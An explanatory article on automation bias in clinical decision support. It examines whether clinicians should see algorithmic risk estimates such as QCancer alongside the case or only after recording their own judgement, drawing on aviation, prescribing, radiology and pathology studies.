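# Automation bias in clinical decision support: showing algorithmic risk estimates with the case or after the clinician's own judgement

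## Risk estimates in clinical decisions and the problem of automation bias

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information for decisions about a patient's care. Some of this software computes a risk estimate, the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop it. A clinician can see the estimate together with the patient's details, or only after recording her own judgement. The order may matter because of automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search through the evidence, which leads to errors when the advice is wrong. Asking for the clinician's judgement first might prevent such errors, but it might also reduce the benefit of a correct estimate.

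### What a risk estimate is

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in which the US Food and Drug Administration explains which decision support programs it regulates as medical devices, repeats an earlier official list that includes alerts and reminders, clinical guidelines, sets of standard orders and diagnostic support. An alert appears when a patient's data meet a rule, for example when two prescribed drugs interact. A diagnosis names a condition, and a recommendation names an action, such as starting a particular antibiotic. A risk estimate gives the percentage of patients with the same recorded features who have the disease, so it describes a group and names neither a condition the patient has nor an action to take.

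QCancer, a calculator that some British general practitioners (GPs) have in their electronic record system, estimates the probability that a patient has an undiagnosed cancer. It uses the patient's demographic details, risk factors such as smoking and family history, and symptoms such as rectal bleeding or weight loss. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, showed GPs its output as a count out of 100 patients "presenting like this". They told half of the GPs that the algorithm was there to support referral decisions and not to determine them.

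An estimate of 4% means that 96 of 100 such patients do not have cancer, but it may still be a good reason to send the patient to a specialist. The estimate becomes advice only when someone compares it with a threshold for action. Kostopoulou and colleagues used a 3% threshold for urgent referral, taken from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. A patient with an estimated risk of 4% would be referred urgently under that threshold, but not under a threshold of 5%.

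Clinicians can make that comparison in a moment, so in practice an estimate differs little from a recommendation, and the American regulator has changed how it distinguishes them. In 2022 FDA held that a risk score for a specific disease was a specific diagnostic output, which disqualified the software from the exemption for decision support. The 2026 text drops that statement, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). FDA now lists the prediction of future cardiovascular events among the single-recommendation functions it does not intend to oversee. A prediction for the next 24 hours remains under its oversight. One plausible reading is that a clinician who sees a risk for the next day can do little except act on it.

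The exemption also requires that the software let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when they decide about a patient. Whether clinicians keep reviewing the basis once a number is on the screen is an empirical question. Psychologists began studying the same question in aviation well before QCancer existed.

### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable trust

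In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, studied how people use automated aids in simulated cockpits. They defined automation bias as using automated cues as a mental shortcut instead of vigilantly searching for information and thinking it through. Under this definition, the bias is a way of reaching a decision, and errors are a consequence of it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that shows the effect clearly. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them which button to press. The other half had only the instruments. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted for another six. The experimenters had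 told the students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right.

The correct information was on the screen the whole time. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. These misses are omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors by following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

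Even so, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost roughly half of that gain on the twelve where it failed. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, who reviewed the literature with a focus on healthcare, similarly report that most research finds better overall performance with decision support but often overlooks the new errors it introduces.

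Those new errors can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures measure how much a wrong suggestion can sway readers, not how often readers err in an ordinary clinic.

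Complacency is easy to confuse with automation bias, which concerns decisions rather than monitoring. A complacent person checks a system's output less often, or less closely, than its reliability warrants. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. They probably occur together in most real errors, but one can occur without the other. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points to experiments in which participants opened information that was sufficient to show that the automation was wrong, and made the error anyway. A log of what they opened would not have revealed a problem.

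Reasonable trust in a usually accurate tool also differs from automation bias. No GP can recompute a cancer risk from the records of millions of patients. A doctor who weighs an estimate against what she knows and accepts it has acted sensibly, even if poor information leads her to the wrong conclusion. She shows automation bias if she relies on the estimate alone when evidence against it is available to her.

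Skitka could distinguish automation bias from reasonable reliance on the aid because her students knew that the gauges were infallible, and so had no good reason to follow the aid when the gauges contradicted it. Clinicians have no infallible reference of this kind. Symptoms are ambiguous, clinicians misjudge probabilities, and when a doctor and a calculator disagree, the calculator may well be more accurate. It is therefore hard to tell whether bias caused any single wrong decision. Better software will not remove this difficulty. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation raises the rate of automation bias, which makes clinicians less able to notice the occasional failure.

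In a second experiment, Skitka told some students that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and she added the word "Verify" to each instruction for half of all the students. Neither measure had a detectable effect on errors. Explicit training about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. Skitka's result suggests that training can reduce one part of it, but the trained students still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions on average. It is therefore worth changing the procedure itself, so that people form their own judgement before they see the advice.

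### Two orders of presentation, and one patient

In simultaneous presentation, the estimate is visible while the clinician first considers the case. This is also called concurrent (the term used in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*), one-step or AI-first presentation. In sequential presentation, also called two-step, second-reader or AI-second, the clinician records a judgement, then sees the estimate and may revise. Psychologists have long used the sequential order to study how people take advice from one another. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, describe the standard laboratory form, the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" estimates a quantity, receives advice and then updates the estimate. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*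 reports a more recent experiment with GPs using the same order.

In a hypothetical case, Mrs Ward, who is 66, sees her GP, Dr Rees, because her bowel habit changed six weeks ago. She mentions that she has also lost weight without trying. Among patients with all her features, including the weight loss, 5% have bowel cancer. Her risk is therefore above the 3% threshold, and Dr Rees ought to refer her urgently. But the calculator in his practice uses only the coded entries in her record, and nobody has coded the weight loss, so it displays a risk of 1%.

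These figures are invented but typical. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* used QCancer to construct 48 descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer. The median risk was 4.65% among those who needed urgent referral and 1.30% among those who did not. Mrs Ward needs urgent referral, but the risk estimate on the screen resembles those of patients who do not.

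Under simultaneous presentation, Dr Rees opens the record and finds "1 in 100" beside the note about her bowels. He takes the history with that number in mind. When she mentions her weight, he may put it down to a change in diet, or not ask how much she has lost. He reassures her, asks her to come back in six weeks if nothing improves, and does not refer her. The weight loss might have made him doubt the estimate and decide otherwise, but the procedure did not require him to work out what he would have thought without the estimate.

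For the sequential order, suppose the practice copies the procedure of Kostopoulou and colleagues. Dr Rees sees Mrs Ward's details and an empty box. He types in how many of 100 patients like her he expects to have colorectal cancer, gives a range he is almost certain contains the figure, and rates from 1 to 5 how likely he is to refer her urgently. He enters 7 for the number of patients and 4, "likely", for referral. After he has answered, the case reappears with the calculator's estimate of 1 next to his 7, and he has to revise his answers or enter them again.

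He now has to account for the difference between his estimate and the calculator's. He may look for the source, notice that the calculator had no information about her weight, and keep the referral. He may compromise on 4 in 100, which is still above the threshold. Or he may decide that an algorithm derived from 2.5 million patients is more accurate than he is, lower his estimate to 1 in 100 and cancel the referral, which leaves Mrs Ward no better off than before. Seeing the calculator's estimate after making his own gives him a chance to catch the error, but he may still miss it.

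It is unclear how strongly a falsely low risk estimate sways GPs. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, as with Mrs Ward. But Kostopoulou and colleagues found that GPs were more likely to change a referral decision when they had first underestimated the risk than when they had overestimated it. *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* interprets this as reluctance to withhold a referral because of a low score. However, all of those GPs recorded their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's estimate, which may partly explain their resistance to low scores. The experiment could not test this because it had no group that saw the estimate first.

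### What the sequential order has to achieve

If a nurse had coded Mrs Ward's weight loss, the calculator would correctly display a risk of 5%. Dr Rees is running late and, on his own, would blame an irritable bowel and put her risk at 1%. If the estimate were on the screen from the start, he would see 5% and refer her. If he had to answer first, he would write 1%, mark referral as unlikely, and then have to reverse a judgement he had just committed to. If he stuck to it, Mrs Ward would lose the benefit of a correct estimate because of a procedure meant to protect her.

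There are thus two things to find out. Does recording a judgement first reduce the errors that misleading estimates cause, and does it also reduce the benefit of correct ones? An experiment that answers only the first cannot tell a hospital which order to choose, because the answer depends on how often each kind of estimate turns up. Let *q* be the share of estimates that mislead, *a* the amount by which the sequential order lowers the error rate on those cases, and *b* the amount by which it raises the error rate on cases with correct estimates. The sequential order then reduces the total number of errors when

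*q* × *a* > (1 − *q*) × *b*.

If one estimate in ten is misleading, *a* has to be more than nine times as large as *b*. With a very accurate calculator, a small loss on the correct estimates could outweigh a large gain on the misleading ones. The inequality also gives every error the same weight, but a missed cancer usually harms a patient far more than an unnecessary referral does, so a clinic using it would have to weight the two kinds of error differently.

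## How seeing the estimate before or after one's own judgement changes the decision

An ideal reasoner would combine the evidence from the patient with the algorithm's estimate and reach the same probability whichever came first. Real clinicians do not always combine evidence correctly, and they also decide along the way what to ask, what to look at and when to stop. A clinician who sees the estimate first makes those choices with it in mind, while one who sees it afterwards has already written down her own judgement.

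| Step | Simultaneous presentation | Sequential presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | She questions and examines the patient with the estimate in view | She questions and examines the patient without it |
| Weighing | She weighs the findings and the estimate together | She weighs the findings alone, then compares her answer with the estimate |
| Recording | One answer | A first answer and a final answer |
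| Revising | She may change her mind, but leaves no trace of it | She may change a recorded answer, and others can see the change |

### When the estimate is on the screen from the start

People who see a number before they estimate a quantity tend to start from that number and usually adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to clinical AI, with the software's recommendation as the starting point. Suppose Dr Rees sees the calculator's estimate of 1%, hears about Mrs Ward's weight loss, a crucial symptom, and raises his own estimate to 2%. He is still below the 3% threshold, so he does not refer her.

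Anchoring affects how a clinician uses the evidence she has, but an early estimate may also affect how much she collects, because a reassuring number gives her a reason to stop asking questions. Bach and colleagues interviewed and observed eye doctors at a Danish hospital where software marks signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on photographs of the eye. The doctors worked faster with the marks but also thought them deceptive, since the software ignores glaucoma and tumours. A doctor who checks only the marked spots could miss a tumour. The interviews show that the doctors recognise this danger, but not how often it leads to a missed disease.

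A clinician can also collect all the evidence but interpret it selectively, as Dr Rees does if he attributes the weight loss to a change in diet. Bach and colleagues mention a case report from the pandemic in which doctors misdiagnosed two patients with fever as having COVID-19 when they had tick-borne infections. Those doctors were anchored by having seen many COVID-19 patients, not by software, but a risk estimate could similarly affect how a clinician interprets an ambiguous symptom.

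All three mechanisms predict that showing an estimate from the start leads to more errors when it is misleading and fewer when it is correct, because a clinician who stays close to a correct number will usually be right. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites experiments by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues in which people followed recommendations more closely if they saw them at the outset. That fits anchoring, but following a recommendation more closely is a fault only when the recommendation is wrong. A shorter search can also be sensible if the calculator is good and many patients are waiting.

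### When the clinician answers first

In the sequential order, Dr Rees interprets the weight loss before seeing the reassuring estimate. This is the main reason to expect fewer errors from misleading estimates.

But his own answer can now become the anchor. Having written 7 in 100, he may look for reasons why 7 was right and be reluctant to reverse a judgement that colleagues can see in the record. Even without a record, people tend to discount advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people revised their estimates after advice but stuck too closely to their first ones. One likely explanation is that people know their own reasons better than an adviser's. Both tendencies should lead a clinician who starts out wrong to rely too little on a correct estimate.

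Bad advice can still influence people who discount it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, reviews experiments in which people's final estimates shifted by almost 50% for advice that they considered perfect, about 30% for average advice and about 10% for bad advice. It also reports that people discount advice from algorithms less than advice from other people. A clinician who makes her own judgement first may therefore discount a calculator's estimate less than a colleague's.

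The sequential order also lets the clinician see whether she and the calculator disagree. Disagreement gives Dr Rees a reason to look for what the calculator left out. The order can protect a clinician from a misleading estimate only when her first judgement differs from it, because agreement gives her no such reason. In a small trial run for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), ten students made yes-or-no decisions before seeing a model's advice, and none changed a decision that the advice confirmed. If Dr Rees had overlooked the weight loss and written 1 himself, the calculator's 1 would have seemed to confirm his judgement. He might even have grown more certain, since *Right, No Matter Why* reports that people become more confident after advice whether or not they take it.

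A clinician who disagrees with the algorithm will not necessarily check anything, because she can move her estimate halfway to the algorithm's without asking why the two differ. In *(De)Noise* (2024), people who reviewed their estimates with algorithmic predictions at hand mostly moved towards the predictions, sometimes changed nothing and rarely moved away.

### The weight of advice

Researchers who study advice usually measure how far a person moves with the weight of advice:

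weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 2%, sees the algorithm's estimate of 8% and settles on 5%, she has moved 3 of the 6 percentage points between her first estimate and the algorithm's, so her weight of advice is 0.50.

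The result depends on the scale. Many statistical models of risk use the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that she does not. On that scale, multiplying the odds by a given factor always counts as the same distance. The doctor's move from 2% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 2.6, and a move from 2% to 8% would multiply them by about 4.3. The natural logarithms of these factors are about 0.95 and 1.45, so her weight is 0.95 divided by 1.45, or about 0.65.

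If Dr Rees starts at 7%, sees the calculator's 1% and settles on 4%, the weight he gives the calculator is again 0.50 on the probability scale but only 0.29 in log-odds. A researcher who works in log-odds could conclude that doctors resist low estimates more than high ones, even though every doctor moved halfway to the calculator's estimate in probability.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, gives about 0.54 as the mean weight in the experiment that Pálfi and colleagues ran with GPs, and describes this as moderate anchoring on the system's predictions. That label is doubtful, because GPs who move about halfway to a good algorithm's estimate may simply be learning from it. The effect on a decision also depends on where the doctor starts. With a weight of 0.54, Dr Rees would move from 7% to about 3.8% and keep the referral. Had he started at 4%, he would have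 ended at about 2.4% and cancelled it. (This assumes that the weight is the same at every distance from the advice, which it need not be.)

The ratio is undefined when the first judgement equals the advice, and it can become very large when they nearly agree. A doctor who goes from 2% to 3% after seeing 2.1% gets a weight of 10. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, therefore left out cases where the first judgement and the advice were less than five units apart. It also limited every ratio to between 0 and 1, so a move away from the advice counted as 0. The average weights were 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), in which people predicted apartment prices, ignores the sign of both differences, so a move away from the advice counts the same as a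 move towards it. Because studies calculate the weight differently, published values are only roughly comparable.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* also explains why the first judgement is necessary. Someone whose final answer is close to the model's may have moved a long way or started there. When the estimate is shown with the case, nobody records a first judgement, so researchers cannot compute the weight for one person. If Dr Rees writes 2% with the calculator's 1% in front of him, he may have come down from 7% or thought 2% all along. Researchers can still compare the average answers of clinicians who saw the estimate and those who did not, or have the same clinician judge the same case on separate occasions, with and without the estimate.

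### How far a clinician should move

Giving the estimate a large weight is good when it is correct but bad when it misleads, so researchers need a standard for how far people should move toward it. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a rule of thumb that it is generally rational to give well-intentioned, independent advice a weight of 50%. Averaging works well for two equally good guesses at the same quantity because their errors partly cancel out, but it can be badly wrong when two people have different evidence about whether a patient has a disease.

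Bayes' rule gives a better standard. The clinician multiplies her odds of disease by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the calculator gives this output for patients with the disease than for patients without it. She has to take that ratio among patients who look the same to her, or she would count the same evidence twice. The right answer therefore depends on how accurate the clinician and the calculator are, and on how much their information overlaps.

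Take the doctor at 2% and the algorithm at 8% once more:

- If the algorithm is accurate and used everything she knows and more, she should adopt its 8%, which is a weight of 1.
- If it used only part of what she knows, and she judged her evidence correctly, it has nothing to add. She should stay at 2%, a weight of 0.
- Suppose instead that 1% of such patients have the disease, and that she and the algorithm drew on entirely separate evidence. Each then has grounds for putting this patient above 1%, and the grounds add up. The correct probability is about 15%, higher than either of them said, and her weight of advice should be more than 2.

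A researcher who cuts off all weights at 1 would not see that last answer, and one who treats 0.50 as the ideal weight would consider it an extreme overreaction.

In Mrs Ward's case, the calculator used only part of what Dr Rees knows. If he knew which part, he could start from the 1% risk based on her coded symptoms and multiply the odds by about five for the weight loss, which gives the correct 5%. This would be more accurate than his own 7% or the compromise of 4%. But showing him the calculator's estimate, whether before or after he makes his own, doesn't reveal what the calculator left out.

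### Radiologists measured against the benchmark

Clinicians cannot work out these likelihood ratios at their desks, but researchers can estimate them from many cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did so with 227 professional radiologists in their working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025).

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. They used a slider to give a probability for each possible condition. Unless they had ruled the condition out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The experimenters randomly varied whether the AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history appeared with the X-ray. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai read all 324 cases, and the experimenters counted a condition as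 present if the specialists' average probability was above one half. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

Measuring how a radiologist updates requires her readings of the same patient with and without the AI. Thirty-three radiologists in Vietnam read sixty patients four times: once with neither the AI nor the patient's history, once with each alone, and once with both. At least two weeks separated readings of the same patient. Another 35 radiologists read fifty patients without the AI and then the same fifty with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once.

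The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but on average it brought them no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error against that verdict by 4%. The effect of the AI's predictions varied by case. Radiologists did better with them when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and worse when it gave a middling probability. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

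Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a simple model:

log-odds with the AI = *w* × log-odds without the AI + *v* × log of the AI's likelihood ratio.

A perfect Bayesian has *w* = *v* = 1. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists had a *w* of 0.87 and a *v* of 0.26, so an AI output that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4. The economists call this automation neglect. They reserve "automation bias" for people who give the AI more weight than their own reading, a definition that covers how people weigh evidence but not how they search for it. The 0.26 is not a weight of advice, so it is not comparable with the GPs' 0.54.

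Some readings got worse with the AI because radiologists made a second mistake: they treated its prediction as separate evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. Neglect alone cannot explain the harm, since a radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough does no worse than she would have done without the AI. Suppose that one patient in seven has cloudy lungs, and that a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and says 50%, while the AI says 30%. If she treats the AI's 30% as separate evidence, she might raise her estimate, because 30% is well above the usual rate. But if the AI usually gives much more than 30% for X-rays that look this suspicious to her, its 30% is a reason to lower her estimate.

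In 21.5% of assessments, treating the AI as separate evidence moved the estimate in the opposite direction from a correct update. In those assessments, the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 4.3 percentage points, whereas correct updating would have reduced it by 8.3 points. The economists conclude that hospitals would do better to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, not both, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

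The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for neglect. The radiologists' probabilities were not perfectly calibrated, so findings they rated at, say, 30% were not present 30% of the time. In a newer version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) corrected the unaided readings for this. The weights became 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading and 0.60 for the AI, which almost closed the gap, so much of the apparent neglect may reflect how radiologists use a probability scale. The model with double counting still fitted best. However, the economists had not registered that model in advance, and their reference standard is the opinion of five specialists, not a confirmed diagnosis.

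These results complicate the case for the sequential order. Most of the radiologists saw the AI's numbers together with the X-ray, so anchoring should have led them to give the AI too much weight. But on average they gave it too little, or at most about as much as their own reading. Radiologists also took 4% longer with the AI, which is only weak evidence against a shorter search, because the time spent reading the AI's output could hide a briefer look at the image.

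The 35 radiologists who read all their patients without the AI before seeing its predictions come closest to the sequential order. If a first judgement makes people resist advice, the AI should have moved these radiologists less than those who saw each patient once. It brought the readings of those who saw each patient once about 4 percentage points closer to its predictions and moved the 35 slightly more, but the difference was well within the statistical error. However, the 35 saw the predictions only after finishing all their unaided readings, not straight after judging each patient. Comparing separate groups of radiologists also provides weaker evidence than assigning the order at random.

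### Whether a first judgement is independent

Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the algorithm's estimate do not give a statistically independent judgement, although advocates of this sequential order may call it independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that, even among X-rays on which the specialists had reached the same verdict, radiologists' unaided probabilities were higher where the AI's were higher, because both relied on the same features of the image. Agreement between a clinician and an algorithm is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgements. The sequential order does not change this, and it could make matters worse if the clinician takes the agreement for independent confirmation.

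Asking for the clinician's judgement first guarantees that she has not yet seen the estimate for this patient, but this protects her judgement less if she knows that an estimate is coming. She may think less hard about a first answer that she can correct later, especially when she is short of time. She may guess what the calculator will display and write something close to it, to avoid having to explain a disagreement. Or she may exaggerate her answer so that a later compromise ends up where she wanted it. In the main experiment of *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, participants received advice only when it contradicted their first decision, and they learned that this was the rule, so they could infer from the absence of advice that the model agreed.

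Agarwal and colleagues warn that clinicians may answer strategically in a related arrangement, where software combines the clinician's stated probability with its own, but they leave the problem to later research. A simple experiment could test directly whether expecting an estimate changes a clinician's first judgement. Researchers would tell a random half of the clinicians that an estimate will follow, tell the other half nothing, and compare the accuracy of the first answers, the time spent and the questions asked.

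Experience with a calculator can also shape first judgements. A GP who has seen its estimates for hundreds of patients with a changed bowel habit knows roughly what it will show for the next one. The Vietnamese radiologists' unaided readings were generally between 1.5 and 2 percentage points closer to the AI's in the later sessions than in the first. They had apparently not memorised individual predictions, because seeing the AI's prediction for a patient did not move their unaided reading of the same patient closer to it two or more weeks later. They may have learned the AI's tendencies or simply improved with practice, since their readings also moved closer to the specialists' verdict.

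Learning from an accurate calculator would improve clinicians' first judgements, but they could also learn the errors it makes regularly. If nobody in Dr Rees's practice codes weight loss, he will see low estimates for many patients who have lost weight, and he may come to think of the symptom as harmless. He would then write down a low number before seeing the calculator's estimate, and recording his own judgement first would no longer expose the mistake.

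## The errors that misleading advice produces and how they are counted

To find out which order of presentation prevents more errors, researchers must decide what counts as an error and how many errors to attribute to the advice. Reported rates in experiments with wrong computer advice in medicine range from 6% to 78%. Much of that spread reflects different ways of counting, because a clinician who decides wrongly after seeing a misleading estimate might have made the same decision without it.

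### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is missing something the automation did not point out, and a commission error is following its wrong advice. This distinction worked for Skitka's cockpit aid, which either gave an instruction or gave none, and it also works for medical software that issues alerts.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degree prescribed medicines for nine invented patients on a simulated electronic system. Each patient's list included one medicine that would endanger the patient. For three patients, an alert warned of the dangerous medicine. For another three, the software missed the danger and issued an alert about a safe medicine. For the remaining three, the software made no checks, and the students knew this. The researchers told the students that alerts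 had occasionally been wrong and that they should always check them against the drug reference in the system.

Students made an omission error if they received no warning and prescribed the dangerous medicine, and a commission error if they left out the safe medicine because of a false alert. The labels describe how a mistake relates to the software, not whether the clinician acted, so giving a drug can count as an omission and withholding one as a commission.

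A risk calculator blurs even the distinction between omission and commission errors, because it displays a number for every patient. Suppose Dr Rees sees the estimate of 1% and sends Mrs Ward home. This looks like an omission error, because nothing on the screen warned him of cancer and he failed to refer her. But it also looks like a commission error, because an estimate of 1% against a 3% threshold amounts to advice not to refer, and he followed it. If the practice had set the calculator to display only risks above 3%, the same estimate would not have appeared, and his mistake would clearly be an omission.

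Dixon's distinction between reliance and compliance fits risk estimates better. Goddard (2012) describes it in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis that includes a systematic review of the field. Reliance is how people behave when the automation signals that all is well, and compliance is how they behave when it signals that they need to act. Dr Rees relied on a low estimate, whereas a GP who refers a healthy patient because of a high estimate has complied with it. Many researchers use "reliance" for following either kind of advice, so it is clearer to say whether the misleading estimate was too low or too high.

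An estimate below the referral threshold is a false negative if the patient needs referral, and an estimate above it is a false positive if the patient does not. A clinician who follows a false negative misses a disease or delays its diagnosis, while one who follows a false positive orders an unnecessary investigation. For suspected bowel cancer this is often a colonoscopy, which is unpleasant, carries a small risk of injury and takes an appointment that another patient could have used.

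A single error rate doesn't show this difference, so researchers often report sensitivity and specificity separately. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom clinicians identify, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom they correctly clear. Goddard's review includes four studies of computer-aided detection in which sensitivity rose with the software while specificity fell. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

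### First judgement, advice and final decision

The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. For a decision with two options, such as whether to refer, this gives eight combinations.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Correct decision confirmed |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Correct decision abandoned despite agreement |
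| Right | Wrong | Right | Bad advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | **Overturned correct decision** |
| Wrong | Right | Right | **Rescued error** |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | **Rejected good advice** (under-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Error corrected despite the advice |

If Dr Rees intends to refer Mrs Ward, sees the estimate of 1% and changes his mind, he has overturned a correct decision. If he intends to send her home but sees a correct estimate of 5%, he can correct his error by referring her, or reject good advice by keeping to his plan.

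Some researchers use the term "negative consultation" for a case in which a clinician changes a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing misleading advice. This is the best evidence of automation bias that a single case can offer, but it isn't proof, because deferring to a tool that is usually more accurate can be reasonable. Goddard prefers this measure to the share of wrong decisions after wrong advice, because some of the clinicians counted in that share had the same wrong answer before they saw the advice.

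Goddard found four studies, published between 1999 and 2006, that counted how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting a computer system. All four used the sequential order, in which clinicians answered before consulting the system and again afterwards. The rate ranged from 6% to 11% of cases. In Friedman's study, which had the lowest rate, clinicians corrected a wrong diagnosis in 12% of cases, so consulting the system produced a net gain in correct diagnoses.

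Such percentages can make the problem look smaller than it is. In Westbrook's study, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases, while the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. They must therefore have corrected a wrong answer in about 28% of cases, four times as often. But only 29% of their first answers were correct, so they abandoned about a quarter of those. The rate also depends on how often the advice is wrong, since clinicians have few chances to be misled if the system rarely errs.

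Another weakness of these studies is that none controlled for changes of mind that had nothing to do with the system. People who answer a difficult question twice sometimes give different answers. To measure this, researchers would need a second group of clinicians who reconsider their answers without advice. The evidence also relates only loosely to risk estimates, since in at least one study, McKibbon's, doctors looked up answers in electronic resources they had chosen themselves.

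The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* has a different design but the same weakness. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate displayed alongside each image, so the aided round was simultaneous and the unaided round provided a first judgement for comparison. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

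In the 560 aided estimates, participants crossed to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected an error 29 times and overturned a correct decision 38 times (about 7% of all aided estimates). An earlier paper from the same group reports the same experiment, so the two papers provide only one measurement of the rate. The AI was a working program rather than a simulation, but it was highly accurate on only about half of the images. A better program would probably have produced more corrected errors and fewer overturned correct decisions.

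Some of the 38 probably had nothing to do with the AI. Without it, the participants' estimates were off by about 14 percentage points on average. A pathologist who judged the same slide twice with that much error could easily give one estimate above 25% and one below it. Chance would also have produced some of the rescued errors, so the experiment does not show how many changes in either direction the AI caused.

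The average error fell to about 12 points with the AI, even though participants changed more decisions from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Both can happen because a more accurate estimate can still fall on the wrong side of a decision threshold. Suppose that 30% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells, a pathologist estimates 40% and the AI estimates 8%. If she compromises on 24%, her error falls from 10 points to 6, but her estimate is now on the wrong side of the threshold. The same can happen with a risk estimate and a referral threshold.

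The experiment also included a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round. Participants overturned 19 correct decisions both with and without the countdown. Their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This suggests that time pressure makes such errors larger but not more frequent, though 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure.

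Sequential presentation lets researchers assign every decision to one of the eight rows in the table. Simultaneous presentation records no first judgement, so researchers cannot tell an overturned correct decision from a shared error. To estimate how many of each there were, they need decisions that clinicians made without the advice.

### Subtracting the errors that clinicians would have made anyway

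*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) made this comparison directly. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI program listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The suggestions were visible throughout, so this was simultaneous presentation. In the other 120 consultations, the program still generated suggestions, but the doctors could not see them.

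The program's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). The display probably did not cause all 29 errors. The suggestion was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where it was hidden, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of these (40%).

Doctors and software often make the same mistakes because they have the same information. The program had only the information that came up in the conversation, so if a doctor did not ask about a crucial symptom, neither diagnosis took it into account. Some symptoms also point so strongly to the wrong disease that they might mislead anyone.

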